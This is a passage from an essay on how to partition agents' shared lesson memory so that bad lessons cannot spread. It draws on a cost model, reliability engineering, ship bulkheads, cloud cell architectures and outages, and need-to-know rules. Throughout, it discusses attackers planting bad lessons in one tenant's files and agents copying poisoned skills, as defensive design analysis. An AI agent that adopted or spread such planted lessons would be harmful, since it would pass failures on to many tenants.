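|---|---|---|
| G | Good lessons that every partition needs | 20 |
| m | Failures a partition goes through to learn one of them | 5 |
| B | Bad lessons, each starting in one partition | 2 |
| h | Failures per day that a bad lesson causes each affected tenant | 1 |
| N | Tenants | 400 |
| D | Days until the operator removes a bad lesson | 5 |

With these values the cost is 100k + 4,000/k.

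| Partitions | Tenants in each | Failures from learning | Failures from bad lessons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 100 | 4,000 | 4,100 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 2,000 | 2,200 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| 6 | about 67 | 600 | 667 | 1,267 |
| 10 | 40 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,400 |
| 20 | 20 | 2,000 | 200 | 2,200 |
| 400 | 1 | 40,000 | 10 | 40,010 |

The total is lowest at the square root of BhND/(Gm) partitions, where one more partition would add as much learning cost as it saves in harm. Here that is the square root of 40, or about 6 partitions.

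Any number of partitions from 4 to 10 gives a total at most 11% above the minimum, so an operator can get the inputs somewhat wrong without much loss. The total is much higher at the extremes. With one partition per tenant, it is nearly ten times as high as with no partitions, because 400 tenants each repeat the same 20 discoveries. Services often give each tenant its own partition anyway for confidentiality, which the formula leaves out. In that case, the calculation is useful only for lessons that contain nothing private.

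Because of the square root, the best number of partitions also changes slowly, doubling only when bad lessons become four times as harmful. If each failure caused by a bad lesson does as much harm as ten ordinary failures (because it deletes files, say), h rises to 10 and the best number rises from 6 to 20. If the operator removes bad lessons after one day instead of five, the best number falls from 6 to 3 and the total falls to 567 failures, which is less than half the lowest total that partitions alone can achieve with five-day detection.

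The position of the boundaries affects G, which counts only the lessons that every partition needs. If 15 of the 20 good lessons are each useful in just one partition, dividing the store doesn't cause them to be relearned. Each partition has to learn only the other five separately, which takes 25 failures per partition, and the best number of partitions doubles to about 13. An operator should therefore look for boundaries that few good lessons need to cross, and measured gains from sharing would be a better guide to where those are than guesses about G and m.

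### Bad lessons that arise everywhere

The formula assumes that each bad lesson starts in one partition and stays there, so it leaves out common-cause failures. Reliability engineers have a standard way to account for these, the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 (Rausand and Lundteigen, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*). It applies to systems with redundant parts, such as two pressure sensors that can each shut down a plant. The model splits each part's failure rate λ into an independent portion, (1 − β)λ, and a common-cause portion, βλ. Here β is the share of a part's failures that come from a shared cause, and the model assumes that such a cause disables every part.

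Say inspectors test the sensors at intervals of τ and only discover failures at a test. The probability that both sensors are out of action when the plant needs them is approximately:

[(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2

If λτ is 0.02, each sensor has roughly a 2% chance of failing between tests. With β = 0, both sensors are down about once in every 7,500 times the plant needs them. With β = 10%, both are down about once in 900 times, and common causes account for nine-tenths of those failures. Rausand and Lundteigen's formula for a system that needs any two of its three sensors to work has the same common-cause term, so rearranging the redundant parts doesn't reduce it.

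The same split works for lessons. Let b be the share of bad lessons that arise in every partition anyway. The cost becomes:

C(k) = Gmk + BhND[(1 − b)/k + b]

With b = 0.5, the best number of partitions is 4 or 5, and either results in 2,900 failures. Of these, 2,000 come from the common-cause lesson and would remain however finely the operator divided the store. Partitioning prevents 1,200 failures compared with an undivided store, down from 2,833 when b was zero. With b = 0.9, two partitions are best, but they prevent only 100 of 4,100 failures.

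A β of 0.5 is a guess. For industrial equipment, the checklist in the safety standard IEC 61508 gives a β between 0.5% and 5% for logic units and between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. Agents could plausibly have a much higher β. Rausand and Lundteigen list the features that make parts vulnerable to the same cause, including the same design, software, procedures and environment. Copies of one agent on one model share nearly all of these features, and models of one family may well have correlated errors too.

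Even unrelated mistakes can have this effect on the total. The formula keeps B at 2 however many partitions there are, which is reasonable if an attacker plants two lessons but less so for mistakes that agents make while condensing their own experience. Suppose one in ten lessons is written down wrongly. An undivided store that learns 20 lessons ends up with 2 bad ones, while six partitions that each learn all 20 end up with 12. Each of the 12 reaches only a sixth of the tenants, so the total harm is still 4,000 failures. Partitions therefore reduce the total harm from planted lessons much more reliably than the harm from agents' own mistakes.

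Common causes need different remedies. Using different models or outside sources in different partitions would lower b, and checking more often would lower D. In the beta-factor formula, the common-cause term is proportional to the time between tests, so testing twice as often halves it. Halving the detection time also halves the common-cause term here. With b = 0.5 and detection in two and a half days instead of five, the lowest total falls from 2,900 to about 1,630 failures.

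### When detection depends on the number of failures

So far, we have assumed that a bad lesson lasts D days regardless of how many tenants it affects. That is reasonable if the operator reviews all new lessons weekly. But if the operator notices bad lessons only when failures accumulate, a bad lesson will last longer in a smaller partition, because failures accumulate more slowly there.

Suppose each tenant's agents attempt 10 tasks a day and normally fail 2, and a bad lesson makes them fail 3. In a partition of 20 tenants, daily failures rise from about 40 to about 60. Chance usually moves the total by about 6, so an operator who checks it will see the change on the first day. In a partition with only one tenant, one extra failure a day could easily be chance, and it takes about 20 days to collect equally strong evidence. In an undivided store with 400 tenants, collecting that evidence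 takes little more than an hour. In all three cases, the lesson has caused about 20 extra failures by the time the evidence is this strong.

If the operator removes a bad lesson after F extra failures, the total harm is B × F for any number of partitions. Dividing the store then makes learning less efficient without reducing the harm, so by this measure the best number of partitions is one. Most operators also need time to find and delete the lesson after noticing a problem. If they need 20 failures to notice and one more day to act, the two bad lessons in the example cause 40 + 800/k failures with k partitions. Dividing the store reduces only the harm done during that extra day, and the best number of partitions is 3.

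#### When harm at one time matters more than the total

Partitions change how the harm is spread, even if the total stays the same. An operator might remove a subtler bad lesson only after 400 failures, perhaps because it produces plausible wrong answers, as most of the contaminated runs did in the hospital tests. In an undivided store, all 400 tenants have one failure each on the same day. With 20 partitions, 20 tenants have 20 failures each over 20 days.

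Simultaneous failures matter more when repair capacity is limited. If the operator's staff can fix 50 failures a day before they do lasting damage, a bad lesson in the undivided store leaves 350 of the day's 400 failures unfixed. With eight partitions it causes 50 a day, and the staff can keep up. By this separate rule, the number of partitions should be hN divided by the daily repair capacity, or 400/50 = 8. Simultaneous failures are also worse if tenants act as each other's backup. A hospital whose scheduling agent fails can send patients to the next hospital, unless that hospital's agent has failed too. In both situations, a common-cause lesson still affects every tenant at once, however many partitions there are.

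The total is the better measure when failures add up, as with small refunds. An undivided store is sometimes preferable, because most businesses can tolerate one wrong answer, but 20 in a row might drive away a tenant's customers. A partition protects the tenants outside it partly by shifting harm to those inside, who are exposed to the bad lesson for longer.

Partitions may also help the operator find a bad lesson somewhat sooner, because they provide a comparison group. If failures rise across an undivided fleet, the cause might be a bad lesson, a model update or a change to a website all the agents use. If failures rise in only one of six partitions, and the other five run the same model on similar tasks, a lesson in that partition is the likely cause, and the operator knows which store to search. This works best with a few fairly large partitions, since failure rates in small ones vary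 too much by chance. It doesn't work for bad lessons that arise in every partition, because failures then rise in the comparison group too.

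## How ships are divided by bulkheads

The cost formula assumes that partitions are equal in size and that nothing leaks between them. Shipbuilders can't assume either, though they have divided hulls into watertight compartments for well over a century. Official inquiries have examined in detail what happened when bulkheads failed.

A watertight bulkhead is a wall across the inside of the hull, from the bottom up to a particular deck. If a collision opens the ship's side between two bulkheads, the sea fills that compartment and stops there. The flooded part no longer helps hold the ship up, so the ship sinks lower until the rest of the hull carries the weight. The ship stays afloat if this happens before the water reaches the tops of the bulkheads or some other opening.

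More bulkheads mean smaller compartments, so a single hole lets in less water. But each one adds steel and takes space from cargo or passengers. Crew, pipes, cables and, near the stern, propeller shafts also have to get past it. If the bulkhead is solid, people have to cross it by way of a higher deck. A door avoids that climb but may be open when the ship floods. In *Effect of Additional Subdivision on Flotation*, the British inquiry into the loss of the Titanic left the question of which bulkheads should be solid to a specialist committee, because the considerations conflict and vary from ship to ship.

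Lengthwise bulkheads can also hold the water on one side of the ship, so it may capsize with plenty of dry space left.

### How the international rule scores a layout

The main international rule doesn't simply fix the number of bulkheads. It scores a layout by how likely the ship is to survive a collision. The rule belongs to SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, explains it in *Revised Explanatory Notes to the SOLAS Chapter II-1 Subdivision and Damage Stability*. The second revision of these notes replaced the first on 1 January 2024. The score is called the attained subdivision index, A:

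A = Σ pᵢsᵢ

Each i is a damage case, meaning one compartment or a group of neighbouring ones that a collision could flood. The probability that exactly those compartments flood is pᵢ, which designers calculate from the ship's layout and statistics of past collisions. The probability that the ship then survives is sᵢ. The ship complies if A is at least as high as a required index, R, which depends partly on the ship's size and the number of passengers.

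If a ship has a single bulkhead, a collision can flood the forward compartment, the after compartment or, if it hits the bulkhead itself, both. In this example, the probabilities of these cases are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which are invented, as are all the other numbers here and in the table. The ship always survives the first case, survives the second 80% of the time and never survives the third, so A is (0.5 × 1) + (0.3 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.74. The table shows what might happen if the designers moved the bulkhead towards the stern.

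| Position of the bulkhead | Forward compartment floods (p × s) | After compartment floods (p × s) | Both flood (p × s) | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 × 1 | 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.2 × 0 | 0.74 |
| Further aft | 0.6 × 1 | 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.2 × 0 | 0.78 |
| Further aft still | 0.7 × 0.7 | 0.1 × 1 | 0.2 × 0 | 0.59 |

If R were 0.75, only the second position would comply. The first move helps because it shrinks the compartment that is dangerous to flood, but the second makes the forward compartment so large that flooding it can sink the ship. No position brings A above 0.8, because one collision in five hits the bulkhead wherever it is placed. Raising A further would require the ship to survive with two neighbouring compartments flooded, which usually takes more bulkheads and smaller compartments.

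A real calculation covers many more cases and repeats them for three loading conditions, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the final index. The rule applies to passenger ships and most larger dry cargo ships built since 2009. According to *Instructions for the Guidance of Surveyors on Damage Stability* (2023), from Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, R is substantially higher for passenger ships built since 2020.

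If a damaged ship would float so low that water could enter an opening and spread to other compartments, the notes also let designers recalculate s with the extra flooding, but they must use the lower of the two results. For ships up to 150 metres long, the allowance for minor flooding through pipes applies only if the pipes between any two compartments have a total cross-section of at most 710 square millimetres, equivalent to one pipe about three centimetres wide.

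IMO regards the index A as a way to compare layouts. It doesn't claim that A is a ship's exact chance of survival, because the collision statistics are too limited and the calculation simplifies a great deal.

### Titanic: damage across too many compartments

The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry noted in *Powers of the Board re Design of Vessels* that the Titanic's bulkheads were higher than the British standard of 1894 required. According to its *Observations*, the designers had spaced the bulkheads so that the ship would float with any two compartments flooded. It would also have floated with the first four flooded, but not the first five.

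The inquiry found in *Gradual Effect of the Damage* that the iceberg had opened six compartments to the sea. The leak in the sixth, boiler room 5, was small, with about the flow of a deck hose. In the other five, the water stood about 14 feet above the keel within ten minutes, and the pumps could not keep up. As the bow sank, water reached the top of the bulkhead between boiler rooms 6 and 5, probably within an hour of the collision, and flowed over into boiler room 5. The inquiry concluded that the remaining boiler rooms would have filled in the same way, one after another.

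So the ship could sink without any bulkhead breaking. With the ship floating that low, the bulkheads would have had to be higher to contain the water. In the modern index, the iceberg damage would count as a case where s is zero.

The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry also concluded that if the bulkhead behind boiler room 5 had reached C deck, the Titanic would have stayed afloat even after every compartment known to be damaged had flooded. A little water also came up from under the floor of boiler room 4 an hour and 40 minutes after the collision, but the inquiry thought it very doubtful that the iceberg had damaged that compartment. Chirnside argues in *Would Higher Watertight Bulkheads Have Saved Titanic?* that people who believe higher bulkheads would have been enough often overlook this evidence of water in boiler room 4.

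### Helge Ingstad: connections through the bulkheads

Early on 8 November 2018, the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad collided with a tanker. The collision damaged 46 metres of the frigate's side, and the ship ran aground about ten minutes later. The crew found flooding in the aft generator room, some crew quarters and a store room, and at first judged that the ship could survive, according to Navy Times' *Early report blames confused watchstanders, possible design flaws for Norway’s sunken frigate* (2018).

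The collision had not breached the gear room, but water then rushed in from the generator room through the hollow propeller shafts, which passed through the bulkhead between the two rooms. Seals in the gear room's bulkheads also failed and let water into the engine rooms on either side, according to the preliminary findings reported in The War Zone's *We Have The First Official Report On Norway’s Sunken Frigate*.

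The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Part two report on the collision between the frigate HNoMS ‘Helge Ingstad’* (2021) concluded that flooding through the shafts made the ship less stable but did not determine whether it sank. The crew left doors, hatches and other openings open when they evacuated, which would have sunk the frigate even if the shafts had been solid. Closing them all could have kept it afloat. The shafts also contributed indirectly, because the unexpected flooding discouraged the crew and influenced the decision to prepare for evacuation.

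The crew left doors open partly because they were under great stress and thought the ship might capsize at any moment. Hoses and cables for portable pumps also kept doors open, although the pumps were too small to control the flooding. The frigate's design assumed that the crew would fight floods from deck 2, which gave them a reason to keep the doors and hatches there open. Crews on these frigates also did not normally close everything when the general alarm sounded.

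The aftermost compartment had a similar conflict. The ship relied on it for buoyancy, but it included the Q-deck, a work deck with many hatches, one of which the crew could keep open while the ship was operating. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority considered it impossible to design and operate such a deck without compromises. A watertight door there also leaked, which the Navy's usual tests with chalk, ultrasound and hoses had not revealed. Testers found the leak only when they put the door under the pressure of standing water.

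### Flooding a compartment on purpose

Designers sometimes connect compartments on opposite sides of a ship so that water entering one also enters the other, which is called cross-flooding. If a hole lets 100 tonnes of water into a compartment centred eight metres to the right of the centreline, the water tips the ship to the right with a moment (weight times distance) of 800 tonne-metres. If a duct then lets another 100 tonnes into the matching compartment on the left, the two moments cancel. The ship floats upright but lower, because it now carries twice as much water.

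Cross-flooding also has to happen quickly. Under the explanatory notes, designers may treat it as instantaneous if the water levels even out within 60 seconds. If this takes more than ten minutes, they have to calculate the final chance of survival from the ship's floating position at ten minutes. The British regulations in *Stability, Survivability and Shipside Markings* require builders to minimise uneven flooding and to make cross-flooding fittings work by themselves where practicable, since a crew dealing with a collision may not have time to find the right valve.

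Water can also collect unevenly between bow and stern. After the collision the Titanic's engineers opened watertight doors in the undamaged part of the ship. Leaving the doors open wouldn't have saved the ship, but the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry concluded that it would probably have kept the ship afloat somewhat longer, because water flowing towards the stern would have held the bow up a little.

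The inquiry's advisers believed, however, that lengthwise bulkheads would have kept the Titanic afloat, leaning to one side, and that the crew could have corrected the lean by letting water into suitable places. Whether a lengthwise bulkhead saves a ship or capsizes it depends on where the damage is and whether the crew can balance the water.

### What carries over to lesson stores

An operator could score the layout of a lesson store in much the same way as a ship's. The operator would list the likely ways for a bad lesson to arrive, then estimate how often each happens (p) and how well the service would cope with the partitions each one reaches (s). If most bad lessons come from text planted in one customer's files, dividing the store by tenant contains them better than dividing it by task. If most come from misleading public documentation for one compiler, dividing by task works better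 because it keeps them away from agents that do other work. The estimates would be rough because the operator has no equivalent of a century of collision records, but they might still be good enough to rank two layouts.

A common-cause failure is like a collision that hits the bulkhead itself. Moving the boundary doesn't help, so the operator can only try to raise s for that case.

Lessons can also pass between partitions through hidden connections such as documents and message boards, much as water passed a bulkhead through the hollow shafts. An operator who checks only the store's permissions could miss these connections, just as the Navy's usual tests missed the leaking door. A more informative test would be to store a harmless, easily recognised lesson in one partition, let the agents work normally for a while, and then search the other partitions for it. The operator should also look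 for openings that exist for good reasons, such as an account that lets support engineers read and write every customer's lessons. Staff are most likely to use such an account in a hurry during an incident, when one partition may contain a bad lesson that could spread to others.

The comparison is weaker for small leaks. A ship can tolerate a trickle through a three-centimetre pipe because the water arrives slowly and pumps can remove it. But a bad lesson may need to cross only once, because agents can then copy it, as they did with the planted skills. An operator therefore can't judge a leak in a lesson store just by how much text passes through it.

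Lesson stores also differ from ships in that every partition withholds something useful, since most lessons do some good and floodwater does none. The subdivision index doesn't count this loss, which the Norwegian frigates illustrate. Before the accident, people had seen smoke spread between supposedly watertight compartments, but nobody followed it up. Investigators traced the smoke to the hollow shafts only after the accident. Some crew members already knew that the shafts were hollow, but the organisation had never processed this as a fault. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority found that the Navy left learning largely to each ship and that the frigates shared too little of what they learned. A warning about the shafts would have been useful to every frigate built to the same design.

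## How software services are divided into cells

Software engineers have borrowed the idea of the bulkhead for online services, where a failure can spread from one server to the next. A large service usually runs on many servers, any of which can answer any customer. If one breaks down, the others take over its work. But some requests, called poison pills, trigger a bug that crashes any server that receives them. When the customer's software gets no answer, it sends the request again and crashes a second server. This can continue until the whole service is down.

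Operators divide a service into cells to contain failures. Each cell is a complete copy of the service that handles a fraction of the requests and shares no data with the others, as AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* explains. A router, a thin layer of software in front of the cells, sends each request to the right one. A separate control plane creates and removes cells and moves customers between them. If 100 requests are split evenly among ten cells, a failure in one cell leaves 90 unaffected.

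The router assigns each request to a cell using a partition key, such as the customer's identifier, which every request must contain or imply. AWS's *REL10-BP03 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of* recommends a key that follows "the grain of the service", meaning the division that requires the least interaction between cells. The earlier calculation similarly favoured boundaries that few good lessons need to cross. If Alder and Birch are in different cells and each cell has its own lesson store, the cell boundary is also a hard partition between their lessons.

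### What cells cost

Dividing a service doesn't necessarily take more servers, since an operator with 30 can split them among the cells. But each cell needs to keep a larger share of its capacity spare. If one of eight servers in an undivided service fails, the other seven each take on a seventh more work. If one of the two servers in a small cell fails, the other has to do twice as much, so neither can normally run above half its capacity.

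Some resources also become less useful when divided. In *Blast Radius Reduction for large-scale distributed systems*, the Huawei engineer Linhua Tang asks whether an operator can split a 100-gigabyte cache into one gigabyte per cell. A cache keeps frequently used data where it can be read quickly, and much of that data is popular in every cell. A hundred small caches would hold a hundred copies of the most popular items and have little room for anything else. A divided lesson store similarly duplicates the lessons that every partition needs. Tang also cites the work of moving customers between cells and of monitoring and updating a hundred clusters of servers instead of one, and concludes that cells are "Definitely NOT for small scale systems".

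Load is another difficulty, because some customers are much busier than others. *Shuffle Sharding*, part of the documentation for the monitoring system Cortex, explains that spreading every tenant's work over all servers balances the load well but lets one misbehaving tenant affect everyone. An operator could send each new request to the least busy group of servers, but *On Sharding* (Bray, 2019) points out that the operator must then define "busy" (by queue length, recent traffic or processor use, for example) and get that figure from every group to the router. In a cell architecture, the router can't balance load this way because the customer's identifier determines the cell. AWS instead tells operators to set a maximum cell size by testing cells until they break, and to move a customer that grows too big into its own cell. In a lesson store, a partition full of quiet tenants accumulates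 lessons slowly, even if it costs little to run.

Finally, some questions need data from every cell, such as which build errors are most common across all customers. If each of ten cells is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, a query that needs all ten succeeds only about 99% of the time. Such queries also make cells depend on each other, which weakens the isolation. AWS's *REL10-BP04 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* warns that a complex mapping service, such as a router that tracks where everything is, only moves the problem into that service. The router is the one component that all cells share, so a fault there can affect every customer.

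### Shuffle sharding

With fixed cells, a harmful customer affects everyone in the same cell. Shuffle sharding reduces the number of customers affected without adding servers. It assigns customers to overlapping groups of servers, called shards.

AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* gives an example with eight workers, which could be servers, queues or databases. If the workers are divided into four fixed shards of two, a customer that crashes both of its workers takes down the service for a quarter of all customers. Shuffle sharding instead assigns each customer any two of the eight workers, which gives 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 possible pairs.

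Suppose one customer has workers 1 and 4, and another has workers 1 and 8. If the first customer sends a poison pill, workers 1 and 4 may both crash. The second customer's request fails at worker 1, but its software tries again at worker 8 and gets an answer. Only customers with the same pair as the first lose the service. If hundreds of customers are spread evenly over the 28 pairs, that is about 4% of them.

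An earlier post, AWS's *Shuffle Sharding*, gives the number of pairs as 56 because it counts each one twice. But it is more explicit that the overlap is harmless only if the customer's software keeps trying the workers in its shard until one succeeds.

The advantage grows quickly with the number of workers. AWS developed the method for Route 53, its service for looking up the network addresses of domain names. Attackers often flood the service with traffic, and buying enough specialised equipment to protect every domain would have cost tens of millions of dollars. AWS instead created 2,048 virtual name servers and assigned four to each domain. This allows about 730 billion combinations, enough to ensure that no two customers' domains share more than two servers. If an attack on one domain overwhelms its four servers, every other domain still has at least two that work.

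### Why the method fails for lessons

An operator might try to get the same protection by giving each tenant two of eight small lesson stores. Neither this idea nor the following calculation comes from AWS. The calculation keeps the 28 pairs but replaces the workers with lesson stores. It assumes that each tenant's agents read from both of the tenant's stores and write every new lesson to both. Suppose an attacker plants a bad lesson through a tenant that uses stores 1 and 4.

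| Stores or workers shared with the affected tenant | Number of pairs | Requests | Lessons, if agents use what either store returns | Lessons, if both stores must hold them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | Service lost | Exposed | Exposed |
| One | 12 | Retry succeeds | Exposed | Not exposed |
| None | 15 | Unaffected | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| Share of pairs affected | | 1/28 (4%) | 13/28 (46%) | 1/28 (4%) |

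Crashed workers and bad lessons differ in the middle row. A crashed worker gives no answer, so the customer's software tries the other one. A bad lesson arrives as an ordinary search result, and nothing in the second store cancels it. As a result, 46% of the pairs are exposed, compared with 25% under four fixed partitions. Larger shards increase the exposure. If each tenant used four of the eight stores, only one of the 70 possible combinations would share no store with the affected tenant.

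Good lessons have the same 46% reach as bad ones, so that reach is partly a benefit. It is also close to the reach of a lesson in a store divided into two fixed halves. Fixed halves would contain a bad lesson better, though, because agents copy the lessons they retrieve, and the copies would stay in the same half. When each tenant uses a pair of stores, an agent that reads a bad lesson in store 1 and writes its own version saves it to store 1 and to the tenant's other store, which could be any of the remaining seven. If every pair of stores has tenants and some of them copy the lesson, one round of copying can spread it to all eight stores.

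The rule in the last column restores the 4%. An agent ignores a lesson unless both of its stores hold it, so copies made under this rule also stay in stores 1 and 4. But the rule also confines a good lesson to the stores of the tenant that discovered it, unless other tenants discover it too. If a second tenant with stores 2 and 8 stores the same lesson, four stores hold it and it becomes usable for 6 of the 28 pairs.

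In effect, the rule requires independent confirmation. This would filter out one hospital reviewer's way of counting patients, but not mistakes that many agents make independently, such as the lesson about fetching pages of results. An attacker with accounts in two tenants could also reach 6 pairs. Since agents rarely word a lesson identically, the operator would need a reliable way to tell whether two texts give the same advice.

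### Two outages that crossed every boundary

Cells protect against faults that start in one cell, but not against faults that reach every cell together. In 2025, Google and Cloudflare both had outages in which faulty data reached every part of a divided system almost at once.

#### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full Google's incident report on Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's services is authorised and within the customer's quota. Every region runs its own copy of the program with its own database, much like a cell, but Google replicates the policies in those databases worldwide almost instantly.

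On 29 May, Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control. Engineers released the code region by region as a precaution, but the faulty part would run only when a certain kind of policy arrived. None arrived during the release, so the fault didn't show up in any region. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields was inserted into the database. It reached every region within seconds, and each region's copy of Service Control tried to read the blank fields and crashed, restarted and crashed again.

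Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and found the cause within ten. They had a switch for turning off the new check and finished applying it everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the largest, so many copies of the program restarted together that they overloaded the database, and recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Some products that depended on the service took longer. *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), from the outage tracker Pingoru, lists the incident as lasting 7 hours and 27 minutes. The outage also disabled Google's status page, so customers waited about an hour for the first official report.

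Google froze changes to Service Control and promised to let requests through when a check of this kind fails. It also promised to audit every system that reads globally replicated data and to roll out changes to that data gradually, leaving time to detect problems, even when there is a business reason to update all regions at once.

#### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and protects them from attacks. One of its products uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model depends on a "feature file" that lists the traits to consider. According to Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025), a program generated this file from a database every five minutes and sent it to the whole network, because attackers change their methods quickly.

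At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions. The program's query now returned many entries twice, and the file grew from about 60 features to more than 200. The software that read the file had set aside memory for at most 200 features and could not handle more, so it crashed. Websites behind Cloudflare began returning errors around 11:20.

The file was faulty only when the query ran on the part of the database that the engineers had updated. So every five minutes the network might receive a good file and recover, or a bad one and fail again. The engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, went down by coincidence. They reduced the impact at 13:05 by routing some services around the failing software. At 14:24 they stopped the program from sending new files, and by 14:30 an older file had restored most traffic.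 Everything was working again at 17:06.

Cloudflare's immediate plans included adding more switches for turning features off worldwide and checking files that its own systems generate as strictly as it checks user input.

#### How a lesson feed resembles the file

If an operator sends new lessons from one common pool to every partition, that feed is much like Cloudflare's file. A program produces it without anyone reading each entry, and the agents that receive it tend to trust it because it comes from their own operator. It is also most useful when it spreads quickly. Separate lesson stores wouldn't help if they all load the same feed, just as separate databases didn't help Google because one system wrote to all of them.

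A bad lesson would be harder to notice, though. Most of Cloudflare's customers on the newer version of its software saw errors that automated tests could detect within minutes. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who had told Cloudflare to block bots ended up blocking real visitors. Agents with a bad lesson are more likely to fail without crashing, as most of the contaminated runs did in the hospital tests. Simple data checks are also less useful for lessons. A program can reject a file with more than 200 features or a policy with blank fields, but a wrong lesson can be the right length and have every field filled in.

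### Staggered deployment

Operators usually guard against a fault that would hit every cell by rolling out each change to one cell, or a small share of customers, at a time and checking the results before continuing. AWS recommends this for code changes and lists updating all cells at once as a mistake to avoid.

Cloudflare already released its software this way, according to its *Code Orange* (2025). A new version first handles traffic from Cloudflare's employees, then from some free customers, then from a growing percentage of all customers. The team responsible decides in advance which measurements count as success or failure, how long each stage lasts and what to do if a stage fails. If the measurements get worse, the system automatically goes back to the previous version.

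Configuration changes, such as the feature file, skipped all of these stages. They reached 90% of servers within seconds, which Cloudflare had considered an advantage because it could respond quickly to attacks. On 5 December, another urgent configuration change, made to protect customers from a newly found vulnerability, interrupted 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare then concluded that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but rarely necessary.

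Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that the company has finished the resulting work. A new system packages configuration changes and releases them in stages, with automatic reversal. If a program can't read a new file, it now keeps using the last good one, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". The company has also begun to run separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. Changes to one of these services reach free customers first. Staged releases can still be frequent, since Cloudflare made more than 50 releases of this service in a single week, often overlapping.

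Cloudflare's outage on 20 February 2026 shows how much gradual changes can limit damage. A new cleanup task, meant to replace a risky manual procedure, was supposed to remove only the blocks of internet addresses that customers had asked to have removed. Because of a bug, it started to remove all of them, one after another. Tuber and Trumic (2026) report in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that engineers noticed and stopped the task after it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks, or roughly 25%. Repairing the damage took much longer. Customers could restore some blocks themselves, but about 300 needed manual work because the task had also deleted their settings, and the incident lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes.

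The Google outage shows the method's main weakness. The code went through every region in stages without a problem because nothing triggered the fault. A trial of a lesson about a rare build error would be equally uninformative if no build in the trial group had that error.

Staging also delays useful changes. Suppose a harmful change causes one extra failure a day for each of an operator's 400 tenants, and the operator needs one day to notice and withdraw it. If the change first goes to 20 tenants, it causes 20 failures instead of 400. But a useful change that prevents one failure per tenant per day reaches the other 380 tenants a day late, so they have 380 failures it would have prevented. With these invented numbers, staging reduces total failures only if more than half of all changes are harmful. If a harmful change does ten times as much damage as a useful one prevents, staging reduces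 total damage when more than one change in 11 is harmful.

Delaying a full rollout clearly makes sense for Cloudflare's feature files, since a bad one stopped traffic and a good one made bot detection only slightly better. The case for delaying lessons varies more. In the AppWorld test, correct skills helped the agent more than incorrect ones hurt it, so a delay could easily do more harm than good. A delay is easier to justify for a lesson that could make agents delete a customer's files. A sensible promotion rule might therefore set longer trials for lessons that could do more damage.

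Cloudflare shares what it learned from the outages with every team. Its Codex, a collection of rules, many of the form "If you need X, use Y", applies to all of the company's code. One rule forbids code outside tests and build scripts from using the programming shortcut that let the oversized file cause a crash. AI reviewers check code against the rules, and code that seems to break one needs additional human review. The Codex has no partitions, so a mistaken rule could affect every team, but agents don't add rules on their own. Experts propose and discuss each one before it is adopted.

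## Need-to-know rules and what they cost

Cloudflare can show its engineering rules to every team because they contain nothing secret. Armies and intelligence agencies hold information that would help one unit but could do great harm if it leaked from another, so they have long experience of deciding who may read what.

In the US, a person may read classified information only if they are eligible, have signed a non-disclosure agreement and need to know the information, according to the IT Law Wiki. The White House's *Access to Classified Information* (1995), an executive order, defines need-to-know as a decision, made by someone who already holds the information, that another person requires that specific item. So an analyst who works on Iraq shouldn't receive secret reports about Brazil, even if they have clearance for secret reports.

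An operator could run a lesson store on the same principle. An agent must then have permission to use the store, which corresponds to the clearance, and must also need the particular lesson for its current task. But whoever holds the lesson has to foresee who will need it. When Alder's agent stored its lesson about generated code, it could not have predicted that Birch's build would fail a week later.

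### Compartments in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project applied need-to-know on a very large scale. General Leslie Groves, who ran it from September 1942, made sure that each member "thoroughly understood his part in our total effort — that, and nothing more", according to memoir extracts in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood* (2025). The Nuclear Museum writes that nobody could travel between sites without his permission, and workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. Groves argued that the compartments improved efficiency as well as security, because they kept people on their own work.

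In Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025), he also warns that intelligence services learn a great deal by combining scraps that look harmless separately. Lessons can be combined in the same way. One about a rare database and another about Norwegian payroll codes might together identify a customer that neither mentions.

The scientists objected, since they were used to discussing problems with anyone who might help. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory where they designed the bomb, insisted on weekly colloquia. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* describes a memo in which Oppenheimer looked for a middle ground between the free exchange most scientists wanted and the strict compartments Groves wanted. The result was something like a hard partition around the laboratory with softer ones inside it.

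In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman gives an example of how contact between groups could save time. Before Los Alamos was ready, his superior sent him to Chicago to visit each research group and learn its problems. He suggested a different approach to one group, which then took half an hour to solve a problem it had worked on for three months. This is a single anecdote from a man who enjoyed telling stories, and he admits feeling a little guilty about leaving without helping other people who had worked hard to explain their problems to him.

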